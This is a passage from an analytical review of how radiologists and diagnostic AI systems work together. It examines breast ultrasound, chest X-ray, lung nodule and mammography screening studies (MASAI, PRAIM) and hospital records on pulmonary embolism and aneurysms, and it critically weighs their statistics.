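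Other models use named features that a radiologist can edit. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes IBUS, a system that takes BI-RADS descriptors for six properties of a breast lesion, including its shape and margin. Separate networks convert the image and the descriptors into features. The system combines these by cross-attention, in which the descriptors affect how much weight each part of the image receives, and the image affects the weight of each descriptor. It then computes a probability of cancer. Changing the margin from "circumscribed" to "indistinct" therefore also changes how the system uses the image.

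A radiologist can direct a vision-language model by adding a location or a search path to the question. The model then generates a new answer from the image and the longer text, but nothing forces it to rely more on the part of the image that the text mentions.

The simplest method is a formula that combines the AI's finished answer with the radiologist's opinion. The AI does not analyse the image again, so this is closer to pooling two opinions than to redirecting it.

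### Adding the radiologist's opinion to the AI's

Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, tested such a formula with 11 radiologists from London hospitals, who had 5 to 20 years of experience. Each read 100 brain MRI cases, drawn from 564 patients with tumours, and predicted whether any tumour would enhance, meaning appear brighter after an injection of the contrast agent gadolinium. The radiologists saw only images taken before the injection, and the researchers checked the predictions against images taken afterwards.

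The radiologists gave a yes-or-no prediction and a confidence from 1 to 10, first without the AI and later in the same week with its prediction on the screen. The researchers then used a formula that blended the radiologist's unaided prediction and confidence into the AI's output when the AI was uncertain. In a simplified example, the AI's probability of enhancement is 55% and the radiologist's answer is equivalent to 20%. With equal weights, the result is 37.5%, which changes the prediction from yes to no. If the AI's probability had been 90%, the formula would not have used the radiologist's answer.

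The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

| Who decides | Balanced accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 0.698 | 0.658–0.739 |
| Radiologist shown the AI's prediction | 0.743 | 0.711–0.775 |
| AI alone | 0.824 | 0.774–0.874 |
| AI given the radiologist's prediction and confidence | 0.841 | 0.791–0.891 |

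Ruffle and colleagues conclude that patients benefit most when a human supports the AI. That arrangement scored highest, but mainly because the AI was much better than the radiologists at this task. The radiologists' opinions raised the AI's score by only 0.017. The AI raised the radiologists' score by 0.045, although some of that gain may come from practice, since they always read without the AI first.

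The small gain came from fewer false positives. The AI's specificity rose from 72.7% to 77.9%, while its sensitivity fell from 92.0% to 91.0%. Across the 1,100 readings, half of which were of enhancing tumours, this meant about 29 fewer false positives and 6 more misses.

The intervals for the AI with and without the radiologist overlap almost completely, which leaves the size of any improvement very uncertain. The overlap doesn't rule out a real improvement, because both versions classified the same cases. The paper gives ten intervals for the AI's results, and all of them extend exactly 0.05 either side of the estimate, whatever the measure, which is unlikely for intervals calculated from data.

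The effect on the AI's confidence may be more useful than the effect on its accuracy. Before blending, the AI's confidence averaged 9.81 out of 10 when it was right and was exactly 10 whenever it was wrong, so low confidence was not a sign of error. After blending, the averages were 8.44 when it was right and 6.67 when it was wrong. A hospital could use the lower scores to select cases to review again. However, the formula uses the radiologist's opinion only when the AI is uncertain, so it is unclear how it could have corrected answers that the AI gave with full confidence. The researchers may have measured uncertainty differently in the two calculations.

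The task is also unusual. Radiologists seldom need to predict enhancement, because they can inject the contrast agent and look. A prediction is useful when a patient is allergic to gadolinium or has kidney disease, or when doctors want to spare a child repeated injections. Radiologists' opinions might add more to the AI's where they have more relevant experience. However, Agarwal and colleagues' formula also brought only a modest gain for chest X-rays.

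Both formulas reverse the roles in co-piloting by giving the software the final decision. Ruffle and colleagues compare their version with a self-driving car that still has a steering wheel. This comparison overstates the radiologists' control, since a driver can take the wheel at any time, while these radiologists could influence the result only when the formula allowed it.

### Giving a model a search path

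Sharma and colleagues tried guiding a model more directly, using the readings in *CheXthought*, in which radiologists and trainees had dragged the cursor over each area of the X-ray as they talked about it. The researchers sorted these search paths into three types. Broad paths covered an average of 11.7 of the image's 16 zones, central paths 10.0 and narrow paths 6.4.

They wrote the paths out as text and added them to the question for two freely available models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and MedGemma 1.5. For comparison, they gave the models randomly scattered points. They tested the models on 300 chest X-rays, half of them normal, and grouped the images by how well each model had done on them without a hint. The table shows the results for narrow paths, which worked best overall.

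| | Qwen3, narrow path | Qwen3, random points | MedGemma, narrow path | MedGemma, random points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-rays where the model had found nothing correct: share recovered | 70% | 12% | 76% | 41% |
| Normal X-rays where it had invented findings: share then called normal | 83% | 21% | 93% | 14% |
| Normal X-rays it had already got right: invented findings added per image | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

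The random points matter because the first two rows include only the models' failures, and some failures will disappear when a model gets a second try with any longer question. Random points recovered 41% of MedGemma's missed cases, and the narrow paths recovered a much larger share.

However, a radiologist couldn't give hints only where they help, because nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong, so the harm shown in the last row also matters. On normal X-rays, narrow paths removed about 104 invented findings from Qwen3's wrong answers and added about 29 to its right ones. Central paths removed about 68 and added about 88, a net increase, even though they recovered 68% of Qwen3's failures on abnormal X-rays.

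### Whether the hint gives away the answer

The people who made these paths were already interpreting the X-ray and pointing at what they described. After about two minutes they could also open the original report, and the median reading took 5.3 minutes, so some paths may reflect the report's contents. A path that keeps returning to the base of the left lung suggests where to report a finding, while a short path through the middle of the chest may suggest that there was nothing to find.

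One result supports this suspicion. Narrow paths were the best hints overall, even though narrow searchers' findings matched the original report in only 68.3% of cases, compared with 78.2% for broad searchers. If the hints worked by making the models search more thoroughly, broad paths should have helped most.

However, Sharma and colleagues tested every image with all three types of path, and the average image in *CheXthought* had only about two readers. Many of the paths must therefore have come from something other than a reading of the image being tested, perhaps from a typical example of each type, and such paths can't show where that patient's disease is.

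Comparing real paths with random points can't show whether a radiologist's path gives away the answer, because random points differ from real paths in both their shape and their connection to the image. A better control would be a real path from another patient's X-ray. If it worked just as well, the path would not be giving away the answer, but the radiologist's reading of the current image would not be helping either. If it failed, researchers would need to test paths from readers who had missed the disease, because a path that helps only when the reader has already found the abnormality is of little use for catching human misses.

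Typed opinions carry the same risk. In the trial that Amoei and colleagues describe, a language model that answered after the clinician often repeated the clinician's whole list of diagnoses. To measure what redirection adds, researchers should record the radiologist's diagnosis before the hint and after the AI's reply. They should also include hints that point to the wrong place, because radiologists will sometimes give those.

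### Training a model on where radiologists look

Training the model on radiologists' search paths might also teach it to rely on the right parts of the image without a hint. Sharma and colleagues trained one model on the spoken reasoning in *CheXthought* and another on the reasoning plus the cursor positions. To estimate which parts of an image most affected each model's answer, they used Grad-CAM on 300 new X-rays. They compared the resulting maps with the areas that people had marked.

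Training on cursor positions did not bring the maps closer to the human ones. The average correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match, was 0.083 for the model trained on reasoning alone and -0.004 for the model also trained on cursor positions. The match improved for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) and atelectasis, but got worse for several other findings, including pneumothorax and pneumonia.

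The model trained with cursor positions was still more accurate on two outside collections, at 62.7% compared with 52.3%. A model can evidently learn from where people point without relying on the same parts of the image. Grad-CAM maps are only estimates, so the true match could be better than it appears. A mismatch between a heat map and the area a radiologist would examine is, on its own, weak evidence that the model's answer is wrong.

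### Learning where to click

With an outlining tool, the radiologist immediately sees the effect of each click. Dong and colleagues tested one such tool, Hi-Seg, on nodules from 1,019 patients. The users were a senior radiologist, a medical student and three people without medical training. The outlines were scored with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. It ranges from 0% (no overlap) to 100% (identical outlines).

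| Input to SAM | Average Dice score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.27% |
| One round, from a person | 65.27% |
| One round, computed from the correct outline | 65.41% |
| Repeated rounds, computed from the correct outline | 75.44% |
| Repeated rounds, from a person | 84.81% |

In the first round, people placed their clicks no better than a computer that already had the correct outline. Their advantage came from seeing SAM's mistake and choosing the next click to correct it. For example, when a nodule touched the lining of the lung, SAM tended to include nearby lung tissue, and a click beside the point of contact stopped this. The advantage was smaller against a newer model given the best computer-generated clicks. That model scored about 83% and 84% on the two test collections, while people using Hi-Seg scored 84% and 87%. However, generating those clicks requires the correct outline, which nobody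 has for a new patient.

The radiologist, who outlined the same nodule seven times, provides the clearest example of learning. SAM's first outline was too large, and the radiologist needed 14 clicks to correct it. By the sixth and seventh attempts, the radiologist was clicking closer to the nodule's edge and needed three clicks to get an accurate outline. This is one person working on one scan, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with that nodule. Researchers could test whether the skill carries over by counting clicks on a series of new nodules.

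The tool helped the radiologist least. It improved the radiologist's Dice score by 1.43% over outlining by hand, but took slightly longer. The people without medical training improved their scores by 3.80% and saved about 30% of their time. The automated methods failed most often on ground-glass nodules, which are hazy spots that look much like the surrounding lung. The radiologist and the student could already outline these nodules well without help.

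These scores measure outlining, not diagnosis. Every image was a slice through the centre of a known nodule, so nobody had to find one or decide whether it was cancer. The accuracy of an outline can still affect a diagnosis, because doctors judge some nodules by how fast they grow. If the outline of a spherical nodule 10 mm across is 1 mm too large all round, the calculated volume is 73% too high. Comparing that volume with an accurate earlier measurement could make a stable nodule look as if it were growing.

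### Correcting the description of a lesion

Removing a single descriptor can strongly affect the probability of cancer that IBUS estimates. For one malignant lesion, Zhong and colleagues removed "indistinct", which described the margin, and the probability fell by 74 percentage points. For a benign lesion, removing "hypoechoic" (darker than the surrounding tissue) raised the probability by 33 percentage points and made the answer wrong. They chose these cases as illustrations, so most edits probably have smaller effects.

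To find out whether corrections help on average, the researchers asked eight radiologists to review the descriptors for the cases in a reader study and change any they considered inaccurate. They then ran IBUS again with each radiologist's version. IBUS performed better with some radiologists' descriptors and worse with others', and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that IBUS is robust to disagreement between readers, which is useful in a hospital where one doctor writes "indistinct" and another "microlobulated". But eight radiologists also corrected the input without reliably improving the output. They may have made too few changes, or their changes may have been no more accurate than the original descriptors, which radiologists had also chosen. The test doesn't show what happens when a radiologist changes a descriptor because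 the AI's answer looks wrong. That would be closer to redirection, but the radiologist might keep editing until the answer matches their own.

In the main part of the reader study, the eight radiologists first judged 300 cases without the AI. More than two weeks later, they entered their own descriptors and saw the resulting probability of cancer, the three most likely BI-RADS categories and a heat map.

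| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 67.9% | 83.0% | 75.2% |
| Radiologists with IBUS | 74.0% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| IBUS alone | 84.6% | 70.8% | 78.0% |

The radiologists found more cancers without raising more false alarms. With the AI's help, they were about as accurate as the AI alone, whereas assisted readers in several earlier experiments were less accurate than the AI. The assisted reading always came second, so practice may explain part of the improvement. It is also unclear how much the radiologists' own descriptors contributed, because no group saw results based on somebody else's descriptors.

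When the AI uses the radiologist's own descriptors, a radiologist who mistakes an indistinct margin for a circumscribed one may get a lower probability of cancer because of that mistake, and then take the low probability as independent support for a benign diagnosis. This is a form of signal dependence neglect, because the AI's answer depends on the radiologist's descriptors as well as on the image they share. Software could reduce the problem by also showing the probability from the image alone.

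### Handing over control outside diagnosis

*Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (Fischer, Robertshaw and colleagues, 2026) directly compared ways to share control in robotic surgery. Eleven doctors and two medical students steered a guidewire through a plastic model of a patient's arteries. The AI alone reached the target in 23% of attempts. When it controlled only the wire's forward movement and the operator controlled its rotation, they succeeded in 38%. When operators could hand over full control and take it back whenever they chose, they succeeded in 97%. However, they also succeeded in 95% when they steered the robot without AI, and in 100% by hand. Being able to take back control therefore made a poor AI usable, but did not clearly improve on the operators' own performance. Operators could see on the screen when the wire had entered the wrong artery, whereas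 a radiologist rarely gets such immediate evidence of a wrong diagnosis.

### When the AI directs the radiologist

Software can also point the radiologist back to part of the image. *Enhancing Radiological Diagnosis* (Awasthi, Le and colleagues, 2024) describes CoRaX, a system for chest X-rays that uses the image, the finished report and a recording of the radiologist's eye movements. It looks for abnormalities missing from the report, estimates when the radiologist was looking at each one, and shows the region where their eyes were at that time. The researchers tested it on 271 X-rays after deleting or negating 93 of the 332 findings in the reports. CoRaX recovered 71 of the 93 and raised 9 false alerts. But the eye movements came from radiologists who had reported these findings, so their eyes had probably rested on them. Kundel and Nodine found that radiologists never look at some of the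 nodules they miss, and CoRaX can't locate such abnormalities from eye movements.

The deletions also made omissions far more common than they would normally be. In the test, 89% of the alerts were correct. If Awasthi and colleagues' system instead checked for 1,000 possible findings and the radiologist had wrongly left out 10 of them, the same error rates would produce about 8 correct alerts and 7 false ones. The alerts might still be worthwhile, because a radiologist can check a marked region quickly, but the test did not measure how radiologists respond. The researchers counted correct alerts as accepted and false ones as rejected.

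### What products in use allow

Products in clinical use generally offer much less than these prototypes. Transpara's click is a limited form of redirection because it can't convey why the radiologist is suspicious, and many conventional programs don't offer even that. A radiologist can edit an AI-written draft report, but the edit does not by itself make the model reanalyse the image. General-purpose chatbots accept typed hints like those in the *CheXthought* experiment, though a chatbot that can answer without using the image may only rephrase the hint. The on-the-spot correction that Gefter and colleagues want is still mostly a proposal.

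## Screening trials and hospital records

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the cases and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Screening programmes and hospitals can show what happens in ordinary work, where disease is rare and radiologists are busy. Their results are harder to interpret because a programme that introduces AI usually changes several things at once. In mammography, older software had already done well in early studies and then produced disappointing results.

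### Computer-aided detection in mammography

The FDA approved the first program for marking mammograms, R2's ImageChecker, in 1998. *Expanding Horizons* describes how it worked. A laser scanner turned the X-ray films into digital images. One algorithm then searched for groups of three or more bright spots, which might be calcium specks, and another searched for larger objects with lines radiating from the centre. The maker had trained the program on only several hundred cases.

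In an encouraging early study by Freer and Ulissey, summarised in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, radiologists found 41 of 49 cancers on their own and the other eight with the help of the software's marks, an increase of 19.5%. The recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. The radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks.

This way of measuring the gain may overstate the software's benefit. The FDA required radiologists to read each mammogram before they looked at the software's marks, and a radiologist who knows that the marks will follow may search less carefully at first. Radiologists reading without the software might therefore have found some of the eight cancers.

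Payment did more than evidence to spread the software. According to *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*, fewer than 5% of users adopted it at first, but use grew rapidly once Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, paid more for mammograms read with it. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare's screening mammograms. *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning* puts the cost at more than $400 million a year.

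*Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* recounts a 2007 study by Fenton and colleagues, which found that radiologists at American community clinics between 1998 and 2002 were less accurate overall when they used the software. A second study, in 2011, found more recalls with the software but no gain in sensitivity, and the invasive cancers were no smaller or less advanced. In 2015, Lehman and colleagues compared readings with and without the software by 271 radiologists, covering 323,973 women, and again found no improvement in accuracy. Even so, Branch and colleagues report that more than 92% of American facilities with digital mammography had such a program by 2016.

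Neither Fenton nor Lehman assigned the software at random, so clinics that used it may have differed from those that did not. But studies of this size would probably have detected a large benefit.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* shows one reason for the disappointment. In this experiment, 19 radiologists read 120 earlier mammograms, including 31 from women who later developed cancer. With the software, they recalled 42.1% of the women with cancer instead of 32.2%, but also 23.9% of the healthy women instead of 16.9%. In a screening programme with 8 cancers per 1,000 women, the same changes would mean finding less than one extra cancer and recalling about 69 more healthy women per 1,000 screened.

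The software did better when it replaced a second radiologist. In a large British trial, one radiologist with the software performed about as well as two without it. Recent trials have made the same comparison with much better programs.

### The Swedish MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI affected each reading.

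One radiologist read each examination that Transpara scored below the maximum of 10, and two read each of those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. Roughly the top 1% were also flagged as extra high risk, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Radiologists saw the score from the start but were told to switch on the marks only at the end of their reading.

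The researchers showed the score early to create "a beneficial bias", so that radiologists would recall fewer healthy women when the score was low and overlook fewer cancers when it was high. They were trying to use the same kind of influence that misled readers in experiments with wrong AI answers.

The table combines the screening results with the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result, before the next screening or within two years.

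| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, the programme found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer human readings and almost the same number of false positives. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read, so differences in skill probably don't explain the results.

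The result for interval cancers is less conclusive. The researchers had decided in advance that AI support would be acceptable if it raised the rate by no more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. That meets the target but does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* includes the phrase "fewer missed cancer cases". This is true of the counts, but the difference of 11 could easily be chance.

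Most of the rise in sensitivity therefore comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. The two groups were almost the same size and should have had similar numbers of cancers, yet the totals, including interval cancers, were 420 with AI and 355 without. Some of the 65 extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them sooner is the purpose of the programme. Others may never have caused harm, but detecting them raises the measured sensitivity just as much as detecting dangerous cancers.

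The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and the number of triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, rose from 6 to 16. The number of lowest-grade in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, did not increase. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade, which tends to grow slowly.

Radiologists in the MASAI trial overrode most of the AI's strongest warnings. Of the 655 women with the extra-high-risk flag, they recalled about 255 (38.9%). Recalling the other 400 as well would have raised the total number of recalls by more than a third. Hernström and colleagues cite this as a sign of how important it is that radiologists make the final decision.

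The rejections kept recalls down, but their number does not show whether radiologists rejected the right flags. To find out, researchers would have to count the cancers that later appeared in those 400 women. Some flags rejected elsewhere have proved correct. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes van Winkel and colleagues, who found that AI recalls that looked like false positives because human readers disagreed "can ultimately prove clinically relevant".

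The AI group's advantage also grew during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports detection rates of 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without among the first 80,033 women, a gain of about 20%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to work with the AI and perhaps came to trust it more as follow-up tests confirmed its findings. Chance could also explain the change.

### The alert in the German PRAIM study

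PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women in the German screening programme, comes closer to showing what radiologists do when they disagree with AI. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, and some of them work for Vara, which makes the software.

Vara's program tags more than half of examinations as normal and about 1.5% as highly suspicious. A feature the researchers call the safety net alerts the radiologist to a highly suspicious examination only after the radiologist has called it normal. The alert marks the suspicious region, and the radiologist must accept or reject the suggestion.

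| Examinations in the AI group | Number |
|---|---|
| All examinations | 260,739 |
| Suspicious enough to trigger the safety net | 3,959 |
| Radiologist called the examination normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled after an accepted alert | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

At least 9% of the alerts that radiologists saw were for women with cancer, about 15 times the share in the screened population. This is strong evidence that a second look after an alert can catch cancers that radiologists missed. It also fits the proposal that radiologists should form an opinion before they see the AI's.

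The researchers write that all 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be an overstatement, because a second radiologist also read each examination, and either radiologist's suspicion was enough to send it to a consensus conference. But the 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, and the study's estimate of the total gain from AI is 1.0 per 1,000, so the alert may account for most of the gain.

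Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues say they do not yet know whether these overrides prevented needless recalls or left cancers undetected. They plan to find out using two to three years of follow-up.

More is known about the opposite case, when radiologists override a normal tag from the AI. In the AI group, they sent 8,032 examinations with this tag to a consensus conference. The conferences recalled 1,905 of the women, and 20 had cancer, about one in 95. Among the women recalled after an accepted alert, more than one in three had cancer. The 20 women benefited from the override, but about 1,885 others had further tests that found no cancer.

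Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the examinations that the AI tagged as normal. The estimated gain in detection over double reading would have fallen from 17.6% to 16.7%, and the recall rate would have been 15% lower than with double reading instead of 2.5% lower. But these calculations include only cancers that somebody found. If the tag made radiologists less attentive, they may have missed cancers that a reader who hadn't seen the tag would have caught.

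The larger problem is that radiologists chose when to use the AI. They could see in the worklist which examinations it had tagged as normal, and some read those in Vara's viewer and then switched to another program for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer at first could not enlarge all four views together. The examinations read without AI therefore included a higher share of suspicious ones.

The researchers made an important correction for this by changing their planned analysis to give more weight to examinations that had a similar chance of ending up in either group.

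| Per 1,000 women | AI, raw | No AI, raw | AI, adjusted | No AI, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

In the raw figures, the AI group had a small gain in detection and clearly more recalls. After adjustment, it had a larger gain in detection and slightly fewer recalls. The adjustment is reasonable, since the researchers tested the method in simulations and got similar results when they repeated the analysis in several ways, but the conclusion about recalls depends on it. In situ cancers made up 0.6 of the one extra cancer detected per 1,000, a larger share than in MASAI, which raises more concern about treating harmless disease.

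### Why these results do not isolate overriding

Both studies are good evidence for the workflows they tested, and MASAI is stronger evidence because it was randomised. Neither can show how much of the benefit came from radiologists' skill in overruling the AI. MASAI compared ordinary double reading with a workflow that combined fewer readers, visible AI scores, marks shown at the end of each reading and an instruction to recall the riskiest cases.

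Suppose one AI flags 100 cancers that radiologists would have missed, but they wrongly dismiss 24 of them. Another flags only 76, and radiologists accept them all. Comparing either programme with ordinary screening would show 76 extra cancers found, but in the first, better judgement about when to override the AI could save more lives.

Screening can also improve when radiologists do not see the AI's output while they read. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which the AI acted as a third reader and the two radiologists did not know its results. If the AI's score was high enough, the examination went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist was suspicious. Screening worked better with all three readings than with the two radiologists' readings alone. The conference still had to judge the examinations the AI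 flagged, but the first two readers needed no skill in using AI.

A trial could measure the effect of overriding the AI by giving two groups of radiologists the same AI output and allowing only one group to reject it. PRAIM also can't show whether its training on the tags and alerts helped, because everyone who used the AI viewer received that training. Neither study tested redirecting the AI.

### Pulmonary embolism and the hospital's records

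Researchers can use hospital records to follow individual decisions over several years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* examines CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung's arteries that can kill quickly but is treatable with blood thinners. The scans come from an American hospital system that introduced AI at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. The data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists, and include seven years from before the AI arrived. Only 53,880 of the scans, read by 169 radiologists, had both an AI result and a radiologist's diagnosis.

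When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the worklist and shows an orange alert with a preview of the most suspicious slice, overlaid with a heat map. Other scans keep their place and get a grey indicator. The alert rarely changed the order of work, because radiologists had nearly always opened the scan before the alert arrived. They used it mainly as a second opinion while reading the scan.

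The researchers used software to extract each radiologist's diagnosis from the written report. The table compares these diagnoses with the AI's, as shares of all 53,880 scans.

| | AI: clot | AI: no clot |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist: clot | 8.9% | 1.6% |
| Radiologist: no clot | 1.7% | 87.8% |

The average radiologist agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones, and the researchers conclude from this gap that radiologists accept a negative result more readily. But the two kinds of override were about equally common, since radiologists rejected roughly 940 positives and 850 negatives. The percentages differ because the AI gave about eight times as many negative results.

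The gap is therefore weak evidence of how much the radiologists trusted the AI. An AI with 85% sensitivity and 98% specificity would have produced exactly this table if the radiologists had been right every time, but the same table could also have resulted if they had accepted some of the AI's errors.

### Learning and deference look the same

Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year and 12% by the second, then the rate levelled off. They diagnosed a clot after a negative AI result in 2% to 3% of cases throughout. Rejections may have fallen because radiologists learned or because they increasingly deferred to the AI.

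A hypothetical example shows why the records cannot settle this. Suppose the AI raises 100 alerts a year.

| | Learning | Growing deference |
|---|---|---|
| Real clots among the 100 alerts | 88 | 70 |
| Rejected in the first year | 12 false alarms and 18 real clots | 30 false alarms |
| Rejected later | 12 false alarms | 12 false alarms |
| Wrong decisions in the first year | 18 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions later | 0 | 18 |

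The rejection rate falls from 30% to 12% in both columns. In the first, radiologists stop missing clots, and in the second they start giving blood thinners to people who do not need them. Telling the two cases apart requires checking whether the alerts were correct.

The overall number of diagnoses does little to distinguish the two columns. In both, radiologists accept 18 more of every 100 alerts. Since the AI flagged about 11% of scans, the share of patients diagnosed with a clot should rise by about two percentage points if nothing else changes. The researchers saw no clear change, but the monthly share varied between 7% and 14%, enough to hide a rise of that size.

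Another possible explanation is that the AI raised fewer false alarms over time, although the researchers say its core functions stayed the same while its interface improved. The staff also changed, and a hospital may encourage doctors to agree with its AI. A practical test would be to have experts re-read a random sample of rejected alerts from the first year and accepted alerts from later years, without knowing what the AI or the first radiologist had decided.

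Patient outcomes do not resolve the question either. The researchers describe mortality as roughly unchanged. Deaths within one year were almost level, at 11.7% before the AI and 11.8% afterwards, but deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, an increase of about five times its standard error. Because the later period included the Covid-19 pandemic and a much higher share of scans from emergency departments, there is little reason to blame the AI for the increase, but the figures also can't show that it was safe.

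The productivity figures have a similar weakness. Each radiologist read an average of 5.3 of these scans a month before the AI was introduced and 10.4 after, while the average time from a doctor's order to the diagnosis rose only from 3.6 to 3.7 hours. The researchers suggest that AI made the workflow more efficient. But demand for scans was growing, and the number of radiologists signing reports fell from 309 in the earlier period to 187 in the later one, so the number of scans per radiologist could have risen without the AI.

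### Differences between radiologists

Some radiologists rejected about half of the AI's positive results, and others almost none. In the year the AI was introduced, the radiologist at the 95th percentile rejected about 65%. The rate at that percentile fell to 30% by the second year and rose again to about 50% by the fifth. The median rate fell from about 20% to zero. The researchers suggest that some radiologists may have deferred to the AI too much at first and then recovered their independence.

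Chance could explain much of this spread, however. A radiologist who read the median of 5.4 scans a month would receive only about seven alerts a year. If every radiologist had the same 16% chance of rejecting an alert, about 30% of those with seven alerts would still reject none, and about 9% would reject three or more. A hospital that monitors agreement rates, as Kottler suggests, would need several years of data before it could draw conclusions about most of these radiologists.

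Female radiologists rejected 11.6% of the AI's positive results and male radiologists 18.0%. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 27. The researchers also compared radiologists by experience and by number of scans, and found no clear pattern. With several comparisons, one result this strong is not very surprising. The records also do not show which group was right more often.

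The system also recorded whether radiologists moved the cursor over the AI's preview image. The table divides 153 radiologists into four groups by how often they did this.

| Share of alerts hovered over | Agreement when the AI found a clot |
|---|---|
| 8.3% | 80.9% |
| 17.8% | 87.7% |
| 26.3% | 90.9% |
| 44.5% | 80.8% |

Agreement was highest in the third group. The researchers suggest that radiologists who seldom hovered were bypassing the AI, while those who hovered most were checking its evidence and finding reasons to reject it. If so, radiologists who ignore the AI and those who examine it closely could override it equally often, and judging them by agreement alone would miss the difference.

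Hovering is a poor measure of attention. A radiologist may skip the preview because they have already found the clot on the full scan, or may hover over it and glance without thinking. The system recorded every hover as one minute, so glances and careful study look the same in the data. Each group also contained fewer than 40 radiologists, and the analysis does not show whether their rejections were correct.

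### The few patients who had another scan

To see how disagreements between radiologists and the AI turned out, the researchers looked at patients who had a second scan within 30 days. Of the 35,896 patients with an AI result on their first scan, 1,375 (3.8%) returned according to the study's text, but 4,095 according to one caption. Either way, very few of those who returned had a disagreement on the first scan. The published percentages are consistent with 48 patients whose radiologist had overruled a negative AI result and 26 whose radiologist had rejected a positive one.

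| Second scan | Radiologist alone had found a clot (48) | AI alone had found a clot (26) |
|---|---|---|
| Both found no clot | 26 | 17 |
| Both found a clot | 7 | 8 |
| Radiologist alone found a clot | 15 | 1 |
| AI alone found a clot | 0 | 0 |

The first row of the table does not show whether the radiologist read the first scan correctly. In 26 of 48 patients, the clot that only the radiologist had seen was gone by the second scan. The radiologist may have been wrong, or the clot may have dissolved, since a patient with that diagnosis would normally receive blood thinners. Similarly, if the radiologist rejected an alert and the second scan showed a clot, the radiologist may have missed it on the first scan, or it may be new.

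The patients who returned were also unusual, because doctors order another scan when a patient gets worse or when they doubt the first result. The rate in this group, 8 confirmed clots among 26 rejected alerts, therefore can't be applied to the other 900 or so rejections. Even for similar patients, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 50% because the group was so small.

The 15 patients in whom only the radiologist found a clot on both scans are the most interesting for radiologists working with AI, because they might have a kind of clot that the AI repeatedly misses. However, the radiologist who read the second scan could normally see the first report, so the two human diagnoses were not independent. An expert review of these 15 pairs of scans could show whether the AI missed the clots for a common reason that radiologists could learn to recognise.

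### Brain aneurysms that radiologists had not reported

A newer study avoids the problem of influence by hiding the AI's results from the radiologists. Researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, ran an Aidoc program on 3,856 CT scans of the brain's arteries while radiologists read them as usual. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) reports that the AI found 55 aneurysm cases that the radiologists had not reported, a 39% increase on the number they found alone.

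| | Radiologists | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 71.8% | 84.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 92.7% | 78.2% |

Based on these percentages, the radiologists found about 141 cases and the AI about 166, including about 111 that both found. Their errors overlapped only partly. The AI missed about 30 cases that the radiologists found, and it raised about 46 false alarms, compared with about 11 by the radiologists.

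The total of 196 seems to include only cases that the radiologists or the AI found. Judging by the counts, both missed about 15 more cases if their misses were independent, and more than that if their misses were positively correlated. The true sensitivities would then be somewhat lower than the published ones.

The 39% is also the most that radiologists could have gained from seeing the AI's results. To gain that much, they would have had to accept all 55 correct alerts that they had not anticipated and reject up to 46 false ones. They never saw the alerts, so the study can't show how well they would have done this. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, false aneurysm marks misled trainees but not the most experienced readers.

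### Reports that start from an AI draft

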